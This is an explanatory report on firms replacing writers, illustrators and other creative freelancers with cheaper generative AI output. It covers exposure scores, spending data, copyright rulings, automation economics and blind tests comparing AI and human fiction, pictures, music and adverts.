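# Replacing Creative Workers with Cheaper AI Output: Evidence, Quality and Labour Responses

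## What counts as replacing creative work with AI?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video from a written request or an example. Since 2022 firms have used it for work they once bought from writers, illustrators, translators, designers, musicians and actors. It sometimes replaces these workers and sometimes helps them do the same job faster. How easily a firm can replace a worker depends heavily on the kind of creative work.

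### Commissioned work and work sold under a name

A retailer may need 400 product descriptions, a game studio background art, a streaming service a Portuguese dub of a series, a manufacturer its manual in Polish, and a magazine a stock photograph of people in a meeting. Each client decides what the piece has to do and whether it does it. The people who read or watch the result rarely know who made it, and shoppers don't choose a product because of who wrote its description.

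Other creative work sells under its author's name. To someone who wants a book by a particular novelist or a canvas by a particular painter, a well-made work by someone else, or by software, is a different product. According to *Craft and Fine Artists*, a career guide from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, most craft and fine artists put time and effort into selling their work and building a reputation, and they advance as a particular style becomes associated with them.

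Caves (2003), in *Contracts Between Art and Commerce*, listed two traits of the arts that help explain why commissioned work is easier to replace: nobody can predict how consumers will value a work, and artists have their own tastes about how to make it. Neither trait matters much for product copy, because the client has already written down what it wants and has little reason to pay extra for the writer's preferences about method. Cowen and Tabarrok (2000), in *An Economic Theory of Avant-Garde and Popular Art*, modelled a similar divide as the artist's choice between earning money from the market and pleasing their own taste. Commercial commissions sit near the market end of that choice, where price and speed matter most.

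The same person often does both kinds of work. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* gives the results of Clementine Collett's survey of 258 published UK novelists, conducted between February and May 2025. Of these novelists, 39% reported that generative AI had already cut their income, for example through the loss of other work that supports their novels. Collett says income from freelance copywriting and translation is declining. So a novelist can lose money to AI before any publisher has replaced a novel. Having a name may not fully protect novelists either, as 51% thought AI likely to replace their work entirely, and 66% of everyone surveyed, including agents and publishers, rated romance authors "extremely threatened". Those last two figures measure fear, while the income figure measures a loss that respondents believe has already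 happened.

### Substitution, augmentation and one illustrator's week

Substitution means that a buyer uses AI output in place of work it would have paid a person to do. Economists call this so-so automation when it displaces workers but raises productivity only a little. Augmentation means that a worker uses AI and stays in the job, producing more or better work. The distinction depends on whether the buyer still pays a person, however much of the labour the software performed.

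Some researchers define substitution differently. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) treats AI as a substitute when it directly produces content that someone then presents or edits, and as a complement when it helps with tasks such as brainstorming. By that definition, a freelance designer who delivers an AI-made logo has used a substitute. Under this report's definition, the case is augmentation because the client still hired a designer.

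Take an invented freelance illustrator with a 40-hour week.

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Talking to clients and working out what they want | 5 |
| Rough sketches | 7 |
| Finished drawings for a children's book | 12 |
| Small decorative images for company websites | 8 |
| Revisions after clients' comments | 5 |
| Invoices, emails and portfolio text | 3 |

If the companies start generating their own decorative images, the illustrator loses eight hours of paid work. This is substitution, even though nobody has lost a job. Using an image generator to try out compositions, so that the rough sketches take three hours instead of seven, is augmentation. The illustrator earns money from the four hours saved only if another client fills them.

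Which tasks AI takes over also matters. *Whose job is safe from AI?* (Harford, 2025) describes a comparison of accounting clerks and inventory clerks by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson. Computers took over the same routine work from both groups: spotting discrepancies, compiling tables and doing arithmetic. Wages then rose for the accounting clerks, because they kept the skilled part of their job, and fell for the inventory clerks, because they lost theirs. An illustrator who loses the website images but keeps the book is in the accounting clerk's position, while one who loses the book drawings and is left tidying up generated ones is in the inventory clerk's.

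Whether AI can take over a task depends on how tightly the task is tied to the rest of the job. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks, one of which AI can either assist with or perform alone. In a "weak bundle", the tasks are easy to separate, so AI takes one and a human does the other in a narrower job. Demand for labour then falls if customers do not buy much more of the product. In a "strong bundle", the tasks cannot be usefully separated, so AI improves the worker's performance without replacing the worker. The website images seem weakly bundled with the illustrator's other work. Revising a book drawing after talking to the book's author seems strongly bundled, because whoever makes the change has to know why the drawing looks as it does.

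AI that augments one worker can still reduce the work available to others. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) covers 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, of whom 21 used generative AI in their work and 16 thought it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for people. Thirteen were in both groups. One of those 13, the designer Mostafizur Rahman, said logos that used to take three to five days now take 15 minutes at most. If every designer worked at that speed, clients would need fewer designers unless they wanted vastly more logos.

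### The forms replacement takes, and why layoff figures miss most of them

The most visible form is dismissal, where a company lays off its staff illustrators and generates the pictures with AI. A company can also choose not to renew a freelancer's contract, or never commission the work because someone in the marketing department used a chatbot instead. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) lists blog posts, marketing copy and product descriptions as drafts that people may now produce in ChatGPT instead of hiring a freelancer. A client may also keep hiring the same person but use the AI alternative to negotiate a lower rate.

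US layoff figures come from a monthly survey of employers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey Data Definitions* defines a layoff as a separation from the payroll that the employer initiates, so a business does not report the outside contractors who work there. If a contracting firm employs them, that firm reports them. The survey excludes sole proprietors and the unincorporated self-employed altogether, according to its handbook, the Bureau's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey*. In a Bureau example about people who quit, six salespeople, a supervisor and two independent contractors leave an insurance company in October, and the company reports seven departures because the contractors are not counted. The same rule applies to layoffs.

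Counting only job separations leaves a large gap for creative work. In 2024, 57% of American craft and fine artists, a group that includes illustrators, were self-employed. When a client drops a self-employed artist, no payroll changes. A commission that was never placed leaves even less trace, because there was no contract to end. Pay cuts are also missed, for staff and freelancers alike, because they are not separations.

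Creators' organisations have tried to fill the gap with surveys. *Brave New World?*, a 2026 report from five UK organisations, draws on evidence from more than 10,000 people, according to Creative Boom's article on its launch. Publishers Weekly reported that 36% of the literary translators and 26% of the illustrators in it described cancelled or redirected commissions, though these figures probably date from 2024. The figures may be too high, because the organisations were campaigning for regulation and people who have lost work have more reason to answer such a survey. They could also be too low, because freelancers cannot see the jobs that clients never offered them, and a quiet month has many possible causes. Counts of job postings on freelance platforms, the websites where clients hire people for separate tasks, measure those missing commissions more directly.

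### Three senses of quality

People who say AI work is worse can mean at least three things. The work may be technically unsound, with the wrong number of fingers on a hand, illegible lettering or a translated dosage that doesn't match the original. It may not fit the client's brief because the tone, format or pictured product is wrong. Or it may lack originality or artistic merit, offering nothing that other work doesn't.

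Technical soundness, fit and artistic merit are separate standards, and a piece can meet one but not another. A flawless drawing of a fox is useless to a client who ordered a badger. A retailer may be content with a product description that is accurate and suitable but completely forgettable. A proofreader can settle most questions of technical soundness, and the client decides whether the piece fits, but no one has the final say on artistic merit, which is part of what Caves meant by unpredictable valuations.

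Originality also depends on what everyone else is making. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* cites several earlier studies that found AI-produced content makes creative expression more accessible but the results more alike. A generated book cover may look original to a reader who has not seen the many others like it.

Claims that AI matches human quality often rest on the client's view alone. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), the source of the most widely used measure of which jobs AI could affect, defines equivalent quality to mean that a third party, typically the recipient, "would not notice or care about" help from a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. That test is reasonable for a product description of a kettle, but for a novel it leaves out most of what people argue about.

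### AI exposure scores

An AI exposure score estimates how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up. Eloundou and colleagues started from a US government database that breaks occupations into some 19,000 tasks, and had both people and the AI model GPT-4 label each one. A task is directly exposed, class E1, if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes at equivalent quality. It falls into class E2 if that would require further software built on top of the model, and the authors put image generators here. Everything else is E0. Their main score counts E2 tasks at half weight:

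exposure = share of tasks in E1 + 0.5 × share of tasks in E2

Counting E2 tasks at half is a judgement, and it changes the scores a lot. Suppose the illustrator's week has three hours of invoices and emails (E1), 15 hours of rough sketches and website images (E2), and 22 hours of other work (E0). Weighted by hours, the job scores 26% (3 plus 7.5, out of 40). It would score 7.5% if E2 tasks got no credit and 45% if they got full credit. The national figures vary even more. By the human labels, 3% of US workers had over half their tasks exposed to a language model alone, and up to 49% had half or more exposed once other generative models and added software counted.

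Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, rebuilt the index with seven newer AI models and found the same sensitivity to the E2 weight. Their version adjusted to real usage data counted fewer exposed workers than the 2023 benchmark when E2 had half weight, but more when it had zero weight. They regard the weight as a choice that no data can settle, and point out that researchers in 2026 still use the 2023 scores.

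Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a different kind of measure in 2026, called observed exposure, based on how people use AI. A task counts only if Claude users perform it often enough for work, and automated use gets full weight while augmentative use gets half. This comes closer to measuring substitution than a capability score does. But it covers only Claude users, so an illustrator whose clients have moved to another company's image generator could appear unaffected.

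A high score of either kind indicates where to look for job losses, but it does not measure them. Mouchel and colleagues state that exposure is not displacement, and Eloundou and colleagues did not try to separate tasks where AI would help workers from tasks where it would replace them.

### Difference-in-differences

To find out whether anything happened there, many economists use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. An invented example: illustrators earn £2,400 a month on average before image generators arrive and £1,980 afterwards, a fall of £420. Advertising budgets shrank over the same period, so AI cannot take the blame for all of it. Event photographers, who have to be in the room, went from £2,000 to £1,850, a fall of £150. The estimated effect of AI is the difference between the two changes:

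(1,980 − 2,400) − (1,850 − 2,000) = −420 + 150 = −£270 a month

The calculation assumes that without AI the illustrators' pay would also have fallen by £150. Researchers usually check whether the two groups' pay moved together in earlier years. If illustrators' pay had already been falling behind photographers' by £100 over each comparable period, the £270 estimate is too high and £170 is more accurate. AI may also affect the comparison group. If illustrators who lose commissions take up event photography, they push photographers' pay down too, and the method understates how much AI reduced illustrators' pay.

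Most studies of AI and jobs use exposure scores to form the groups they compare, so the groups are questionable if the scores are. Comparing groups also misses any harm that affects everyone equally, as Anthropic acknowledges about its own comparison of highly exposed and unexposed American workers. Small effects are also hard to distinguish from noise. Anthropic estimated that it could detect a gap in unemployment of roughly one percentage point. Studies that find no significant effect therefore need to report how large an effect they could have detected.

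### The tools, by date

A study's date matters as much as its method, because freelancers and clients had very different AI tools in 2023 than in 2026.

- 2022: OpenAI announced the image generator DALL·E 2 in April. Midjourney opened to the public in July, and Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download, in August. ChatGPT followed on 30 November.
- 2023: ElevenLabs opened a test version of its synthetic voice tool in January. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger text model, in March.
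- 2024: OpenAI announced Sora, which made videos of up to a minute, in February but did not yet release it, and the music generator Suno reached version 3 in March, as nhlocal's *Artificial Intelligence Timeline* records. Sora's wide release came in December, with Google's Veo 2 a week behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Google and Runway race to generate AI video* (2025).
- 2025: On 20 May Google launched Veo 3 for video and Imagen 4 for images and widened access to its music model Lyria 2, as Collins (2025) announced in *Fuel your creativity with new generative media models and tools*. Sora 2 added synchronised sound in September. The newsletter writer Khulan credits Google's Nano Banana Pro, released in November, with reliable lettering inside images and characters that stay the same from one picture to the next.
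- 2026: ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 generated video and sound in a single pass. The company paused its worldwide release to software developers in late February, RCTV reported, after Hollywood studios sent legal demands over copyright. In March Nielsen (2026), in *UX Roundup*, noted version 5.5 of Suno.

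## Why would a firm accept weaker work?

A firm can prefer an illustrator's picture and still use an AI-generated one, because a much lower price may make up for the lower quality.

### The firm's calculation

Switching to AI pays when the firm loses less value through lower quality than it saves in money:

value of human work − value of AI work < price of human work − (cost of AI work + checking + correction + expected mistakes)

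A hypothetical firm needs a picture for an advertisement. An illustrator's picture would be worth $1,000 to the firm, and the illustrator charges $400. A generated picture would be worth only $700, but it costs $45, including the time of the employee who reviews it. The firm gives up $300 of value to save $355, so it is $55 better off using AI.

| | Illustrator | AI | AI with a 2% risk of embarrassment |
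|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the firm | $1,000 | $700 | $700 |
| Cost, including review | $400 | $45 | $45 |
| Expected cost of embarrassment | $0 | $0 | $60 |
| Firm's gain | $600 | $655 | $595 |

The last column includes a 2% chance that the employee misses an embarrassing mistake, such as a rival's logo in the background, and it costs the firm $3,000. That adds an average of $60 per picture, enough to make the illustrator the better choice. Illustrators make mistakes too, so the 2% is the extra risk from using AI.

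A firm could take a long time to discover a risk that small. A firm that generates ten pictures has an 82% chance of no embarrassment, in which case it will seem to have gained $550. Only a firm that generates hundreds of pictures is likely to learn from its own experience that the switch was a mistake.

Staff time can matter just as much. Generating a picture costs very little, so most of the $45 is probably the reviewer's time. If the reviewer costs $60 an hour, another 55 minutes of checking and retouching would wipe out the firm's advantage. A manager who notices that the firm no longer pays an illustrator, but doesn't track the reviewer's hours, will overestimate the saving.

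The $700 is the hardest figure to estimate. A firm cares about quality only as far as it affects the firm's income. The loss may be far less than $300 if customers dislike the picture but buy the product anyway, or far more if they take a generated picture as a sign of a shoddy product. Whether audiences notice or mind has to be measured, and it varies with the kind of work.

Some AI-generated pictures don't replace an illustrator's work. Suppose an illustration for a blog post would be worth $300 to a firm but cost $400, so the firm would never have commissioned it. A generated version worth $210 and costing $45 would still leave the firm $165 better off. The number of AI pictures a firm publishes is therefore a poor guide to how many commissions it has cancelled.

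### When the switch is wasteful

The firm's $55 gain leaves out the illustrator, who loses a $400 commission but gets the time back. If that time is worth $300 elsewhere, the illustrator is $100 worse off. Economists call the combined gain to both sides total surplus. With the illustrator, total surplus is $700, the picture's $1,000 value minus $300 for the illustrator's time. With AI it is $655, so the switch benefits the firm but reduces total surplus by $45.

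If the illustrator's time is worth $400 elsewhere, losing the commission costs the illustrator nothing, and switching to AI raises total surplus from $600 to $655 instead of lowering it. The switch raises total surplus whenever the illustrator's time is worth more than $345 elsewhere.

In the wasteful case, the illustrator could keep the job by charging less, so AI would lower their pay without replacing them. At $330, the firm would gain $670, more than it would from AI, and the illustrator would earn $30 more than elsewhere. Any price between $300 and $345 would leave both better off than if the firm switched to AI.

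They might not reach that deal for several reasons. The illustrator may not know that software is the competition, or may fear that one discount will set the price of every later job. Haggling also takes time, with only $45 to gain. If the firm never gets in touch, the illustrator has no chance to make an offer.

The value of the illustrator's time elsewhere also depends on how many other firms switch to AI. An illustrator who loses a client may quickly find another at the same rate, but if thousands lose clients in the same year, they compete for the remaining commissions and their time is worth less. A switch that would raise total surplus when few firms make it can therefore lower total surplus when many do.

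### Copyright in AI output

A generated picture may also be worth less because the firm cannot stop others from copying it. US copyright protects only what a human has authored. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) that purely AI-generated material gets no protection and that, with current tools, prompts alone do not give a user enough control to count as the author. People keep the copyright in their own contributions, such as a drawing that remains visible in the output or creative changes they make afterwards, which the Office judges case by case.

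The US Copyright Office does not think that writing more prompts is enough to make AI output copyrightable. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the Office tested a prompt and found that it had not controlled details of the picture such as the clothes beneath a character's robe. The Office also rejected the argument that repeated prompting should count, because US copyright does not reward effort alone.

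Jason Allen is challenging this position in court. Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a digital art prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He wrote more than 600 prompts and compares his use of AI to a photographer's use of a camera, according to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*. In its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (January 2026), the U.S. Copyright Office replied that supplying ideas and choosing a favourite from the results did not make him the author of Midjourney's image. The Office would have registered his Photoshop changes if he had disclaimed the rest. It added that it had registered thousands of works created using AI.

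Allen's case was still pending in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court held that a work must have a human author to get copyright, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) interprets this as settling that AI itself cannot be an author. How much a person must add is still in dispute.

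The lack of copyright hardly matters for much commissioned work. A shop loses almost nothing if a rival copies its description of a kettle, and few people want to steal a picture from an old company newsletter. The lack of copyright is a much stronger deterrent when a firm plans to sell copies or license the work for years. A game studio that hopes to put a character on merchandise needs to be able to stop other companies from doing the same. In the advertising example, the firm would return to the illustrator if weaker rights reduced the value of the generated picture by more than another $55.

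The firm could pay someone to rework the picture, but that adds to the cost, and copyright would cover only the human changes. It could also keep quiet about how it made the picture and hope nobody dares to copy it. That works less well if the firm needs to sue, because US law generally requires registration first, and the Copyright Office requires applicants to disclaim any AI-generated material beyond a trivial amount. An agency that has promised its client the copyright in a picture has nothing to hand over if no copyright exists.

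### What firms on Ramp spent

The example assumes that AI costs about a ninth as much as the illustrator. Few researchers can see what firms actually pay, but Stevens (2026) works for Ramp, whose cards and bill-payment software thousands of businesses use. His paper, *Payrolls to Prompts*, tracks what they spent on seven freelance platforms, including Upwork and Fiverr, and on the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025.

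The platforms' share of total spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the two AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that paid for freelance platforms in the second quarter of 2022 paid them nothing three years later. Stevens also found that the amount firms spent on the platforms was falling by the third quarter of 2024 and kept falling, so the platforms' share did not shrink only because firms spent more on other things.

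Companies can cut freelancers easily. Ramp's *AI's first substitution* points out that a company can let a freelancer's contract expire without paying severance, and that jobs such as designing a logo or writing a blog post are well defined and require little knowledge of the company.

The sample somewhat exaggerates the decline. Stevens included only firms that used the platforms in both the first and second quarters of 2022. Some of these firms would have finished their projects and stopped hiring freelancers even without AI, and the sample excludes firms that started using the platforms later, which would have helped offset that loss.

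Stevens estimated the saving using difference-in-differences. He sorted the firms into four groups by the share of their spending that went to freelance platforms in the second quarter of 2022, reasoning that those that relied most on freelancers had the most to gain from AI. By the third quarter of 2025, the platforms' share of spending had fallen by 15 percentage points more in the most reliant group than in the least reliant, and the AI companies' share had risen by 0.8 points more. Stevens estimates that the most reliant firms spent an extra $0.03 on AI for every dollar they cut from the platforms. His estimate for the second most reliant group was $0.30, though it was statistically significant only in the final quarter. He thinks the true figure is probably between the two.

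Those estimates are far apart. Spending $0.03 to replace a dollar would make AI about 33 times cheaper, while spending $0.30 would make it only about three times cheaper. The $0.03 figure also does not match the paper's own summary, where Stevens describes the saving as "20 to 25x". Dividing his 0.8 points by his 15 gives about $0.05, or 19 times cheaper.

None of these figures includes the full cost of replacing a freelancer. The method subtracts any increase in AI spending that also occurred at the least reliant firms, so if every firm buys the same ChatGPT subscriptions, the estimate excludes their cost. Stevens could not see what firms spent on running AI in-house or on extra engineers, and payments to AI companies do not include the hours employees spend writing prompts and checking results. He also left out Google, Microsoft and Meta because he could not reliably identify spending on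 their AI products. A firm that replaced its illustrator with Midjourney would appear to have saved the illustrator's fee without spending anything on AI.

The most reliant firms' spending on freelancers may have been falling before ChatGPT existed, since they were spending significantly more in late 2021 than in the first half of 2022. Stevens notes this possible pre-trend, but argues that the later drop was much larger and lasted. Firms were also sorted by a single quarter's spending, so some will land in the top group because they had one big project that spring, and their spending would fall once it ended. Comparing the two groups does not remove this effect, because firms that spent almost nothing on freelancers had little left to cut.

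The data also cover all kinds of freelance work, including programming and consulting, and Stevens does not report illustration or writing separately. His study is good evidence that firms that once paid freelancers moved away from the platforms while they were buying AI. It is much weaker evidence of how much they saved, and it contains nothing on whether the work got worse.

### Does the "so-so automation" label fit?

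A saving for the firm can still be bad for workers as a whole. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat production as a collection of tasks, each done by people or by machines. When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it lose that work, which is the displacement effect. Costs also fall, so firms produce more and need more people for the tasks people still do, which is the productivity effect. In a survey of the research, Restrepo describes the two effects as opposing.

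In the simplest version of their model, automating a small share of tasks changes the total amount paid to workers by roughly:

share of tasks automated × [ln(cost using people ÷ cost using machines) − 1 ÷ share of tasks done by people]

The logarithm is the productivity effect and the fraction after the minus sign is the displacement effect. If people do 60% of all tasks, a machine has to make a task about 5.3 times cheaper before total pay rises. But a firm will adopt the machine as soon as it is even slightly cheaper than a person. At that point the productivity effect is close to zero, so workers as a group lose. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technology "so-so" when it is cheap enough for firms to adopt but not cheap enough to raise total pay.

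Acemoglu says in Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality* that technologies such as self-checkout tills and automated phone menus reduce firms' costs by just "a little bit", which gives firms no reason to hire or pay other workers more. New kinds of work can also make up for displacement. According to Axios' *The problem with automation* (2019), the assembly line created jobs for engineers, machinists and financiers, while recent automation has mostly removed jobs without adding many new tasks.

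Generative AI can fit the label despite its low price, because its output can be worse. A $45 AI picture that replaces a $400 illustration is almost nine times cheaper, well past the threshold of 5.3. But because the AI picture is worse, the firm is only $55 better off, as if it had found an equally good illustrator who charged $345. Adjusted for quality, the AI picture is only 1.16 times cheaper. If firms automated 1% of all tasks on those terms, total pay would fall by about 1.5%. If the AI pictures were as good as the illustrator's, total pay would rise by about 0.5%.

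A very cheap technology can still be so-so if its output is weak enough. In this example, the generated picture would have to be worth about $970, nearly as much as the illustrator's, before total pay rose. The model is crude and the exact threshold is unreliable, but it shows why we cannot judge whether AI is so-so from its price alone. We cannot judge this from Stevens's figures either, because he measured spending and not quality.

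Ramp's later research gives some support to the idea that the productivity effect is large. In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) matched AI spending to employment records at 21,559 US firms. Two years after they began paying for AI, the firms that spent most on it per employee had about 10% more staff than similar firms that had not yet started, with the growth concentrated in the information sector. Firms that spent less showed no clear change. The study used later adopters for comparison because firms that adopt AI tend to be growing faster already, but firms may also buy AI just as they prepare to expand.

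Even if AI caused that growth, it may not have helped the people whose work it replaced. Like the US layoff figures, the study leaves out freelancers, so a company that stopped buying illustrations on Fiverr and hired two salespeople would appear only as a company that grew.

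## Is AI creative work worse, and do audiences mind who made it?

The advertising example assumed that an AI-generated picture was worth $700 to the firm and an illustrator's $1,000. Blind tests, in which judges don't know whether a person or an AI made the work, can show whether such a gap exists. Researchers have run them on fiction, poems, pictures, songs and adverts. AI work clearly loses some of these tests and wins others, and different judges can reach opposite verdicts on the same pieces.

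### Fiction

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared three AI models with 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. The writers wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. The 2024 models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from the same instructions, which consisted of 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and an outline of the passage's events.

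Readers then chose between a human passage and an AI one, based on either writing quality or closeness to the author's style. The 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 general readers with college degrees made 10,920 judgments in total.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which make a preference look stronger than it is. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If readers choose the AI passage 60% of the time, its odds are 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5, and the human passage's odds are 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67. Dividing 1.5 by 0.67 gives an odds ratio of 2.25. A ratio of 1 is a tie, and anything above 1 favours AI. In this example, the AI passage gets only 1.5 times as many votes as the human one, although the odds ratio is 2.25.

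When given only instructions, the models did badly with trained readers, with odds ratios of 0.16 for style and 0.13 for quality. These readers chose the AI passage for quality about 27% of the time, while general readers chose it about 57% of the time (an odds ratio of 1.82). A magazine's editor and its subscribers could therefore easily prefer different passages.

The subscribers would also disagree with each other. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, general readers' agreement about quality was 0.08 and trained readers' was 0.41. The 57% is a slight overall preference among people with very different tastes.

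The researchers then tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors as ebooks, cut them into short excerpts and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each. For each author, they trained a separate copy of GPT-4o to turn these descriptions back into that author's prose. They left out the passages used in the contest.

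| Readers and question | Instructions only: odds ratio (AI chosen) | Fine-tuned: odds ratio (AI chosen) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Trained, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General, style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General, quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

Fine-tuning reversed the trained readers' verdict, seemingly in part because it removed habits such as clichés, which trained readers had marked down and general readers had not. The detection program Pangram flagged 97% of the passages written from instructions alone as AI-generated, but only 3% of those written after fine-tuning.

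Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81. The MFA writers would have earned $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. But the $81 covers only raw text, which somebody still has to turn into a novel. If an editor spent 200 hours doing so at $60 an hour, the saving would fall from 99.7% to about 50%.

The contest favoured the fine-tuned models. Each had trained on an author's entire output, while the human writers had 20 excerpts and were paid $75 a passage to imitate somebody else. The fine-tuned results also rest on just 30 AI passages, one per author. They show that AI can outperform a talented imitator of Atwood over a page, which is much easier than outperforming Atwood herself.

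In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked the writers how they felt about the results. The paper seems to describe the same contest with a smaller group of general readers, so it isn't independent confirmation. Trained judges preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases when the models had only instructions, and AI writing in 62% after the models were fine-tuned. These margins are wider than those in the individual votes, possibly because they count the majority verdict of the three trained judges who read each pair.

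General readers tended to praise passages for being easy to follow, while the writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives and sentence structure. In interviews, 21 of the writers learned that they had preferred AI passages. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some doubted their own expertise. Some began to value writing for the process and intention behind it, which blind tests cannot measure.

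General readers also favoured AI writing in other tests. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI ones. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) describes an experiment by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, in which 1,682 people rated short stories by people and by ChatGPT and gave the ChatGPT stories higher ratings.

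### Pictures, poems and songs

In the autumn of 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten showed its readers 50 pictures and asked which a person had made. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the answers of the 11,123 people who took the test. The median score was 60%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Even people who called art their job or greatest passion averaged 67%. AI pictures made up 52% of the test and 56% of people's favourites, and the most popular picture, *Riverside Cafe*, was AI-generated.

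The blogger took the AI pictures from people who make AI art and excluded any with mangled hands or garbled lettering. The test therefore shows what the image generators of 2024 could do with skilled users and strict selection. A marketing assistant who accepts the first result would probably do worse. The human pictures were well-regarded works from the fifteenth century onwards, so the AI pictures were compared against a high standard.

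Chen and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated five poems by ChatGPT 3.5 and five by human poets, including Chaucer, Shakespeare and Dickinson, without knowing who wrote them. The AI poems averaged 5.30 out of 7 for quality and the human poems 4.18. ChatGPT 3.5 was already weak by the standards of 2024, so this result may reflect how untrained readers judge poems more than the model's ability. If they value writing that is easy to follow, they would be unlikely to rate Chaucer highly.

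*AI-Generated Music Is Everywhere* (Sayers, 2026) reports that only 3% of listeners can tell AI music from human music. *Human Musicians Reclaim AI-Generated Hit "Through My Soul"* (ArtistDirect, 2026) gives the same result, from the streaming service Deezer, as 97% of listeners who can't tell the difference. Someone guessing between two answers would be right half the time, so 3% can't be the average score. It is more likely the share of people who passed a stricter test, such as identifying every track correctly.

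Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Humanity*, collected songs that ordinary users had made with the music generator Suno. Listeners heard one of these and one human song, and had to identify the AI song. They did so more reliably when the two songs were similar, and mostly explained their choices by the singing and by technical features of the sound. So people can hear some differences when they can compare an AI song directly with a similar human one, which they can't do when listening to a playlist. Being able to tell the songs apart also doesn't show which one people prefer, and Suno has released newer versions since the study.

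### Adverts

Advertisers record what people do as well as what they say. In *AI in disguise*, Exner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) studied Taboola, which places adverts on news websites. In July 2023 Taboola gave advertisers a free tool that made pictures with Stable Diffusion 2. Advertisers often run several versions of an advert at once, so the researchers could compare AI and human-made pictures that the same advertiser launched on the same day for the same product and campaign. The comparison covered 4,633 adverts.

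Viewers clicked on adverts with AI-made pictures 0.76% of the time and on adverts with pictures made by people 0.65% of the time. But the gap disappeared when the researchers compared adverts within the same campaign, perhaps because AI pictures had appeared more often in campaigns that drew more clicks anyway.

The average combines very different results. Exner and colleagues asked five people to rate how AI-generated each picture looked. Among pictures that looked definitely human-made, the AI ones drew about a third more clicks than the human ones. Among those that looked definitely AI-generated, the AI ones drew about a fifth fewer clicks than the human ones. Pictures that look AI-generated may also be worse in other ways, though the researchers adjusted for features such as colour, sharpness and the size of any faces.

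More recent field tests have favoured AI more clearly. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* (2025) reports that adverts made entirely by AI drew up to 19% more clicks than adverts by human experts. That figure comes from a field test on Google's display advertising network, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*. Using AI to modify an expert's advert brought no significant improvement, and the researchers think this is because the existing design limited the AI.

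INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) reports an even larger lead for AI in an Instagram campaign for an outdoor-activities company. Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura built a system that learned which generated backgrounds performed well while keeping to the company's brand standards. People clicked on its pictures 0.98% of the time, compared with 0.65% for a professional designer's. An AI system built only to make attractive pictures reached 0.78%, so much of the lead seems to have come from learning what people clicked on. A designer with the same feedback might also have improved. In a second test 18 months later, the lead had almost disappeared, at 3.38% against 3.24% for the company's current human-made campaign, although nobody had retrained the system.

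The University of Hamburg's *New Paper in the Journal of Marketing* (2025) reports that adverts made by image models trained for advertising goals, such as attention or interest in buying, often outperform traditional ones. As with the novelists, a model trained for the job can do much better than one given only instructions.

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) compared nearly 2,000 adverts made either by two people or by one person working with an AI agent. It found no significant overall difference between the two kinds of team. The AI did improve the text, which the researchers linked to about 1% more clicks.

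Video is harder for AI. Ipsos' *AI Ads Are Good Enough* describes a test of 20 adverts on 3,000 American consumers. For each of ten major brands, Google's Gemini worked out the brief behind an existing advert and wrote a list of shots for a new one, which OpenAI's Sora 2 then generated. No person contributed any creative ideas. The human adverts scored 14% higher on Ipsos' prediction of short-term sales and 17% higher on its prediction of long-term benefit to the brand. Only a quarter of the people who saw an AI advert were at least somewhat confident that AI had made it.

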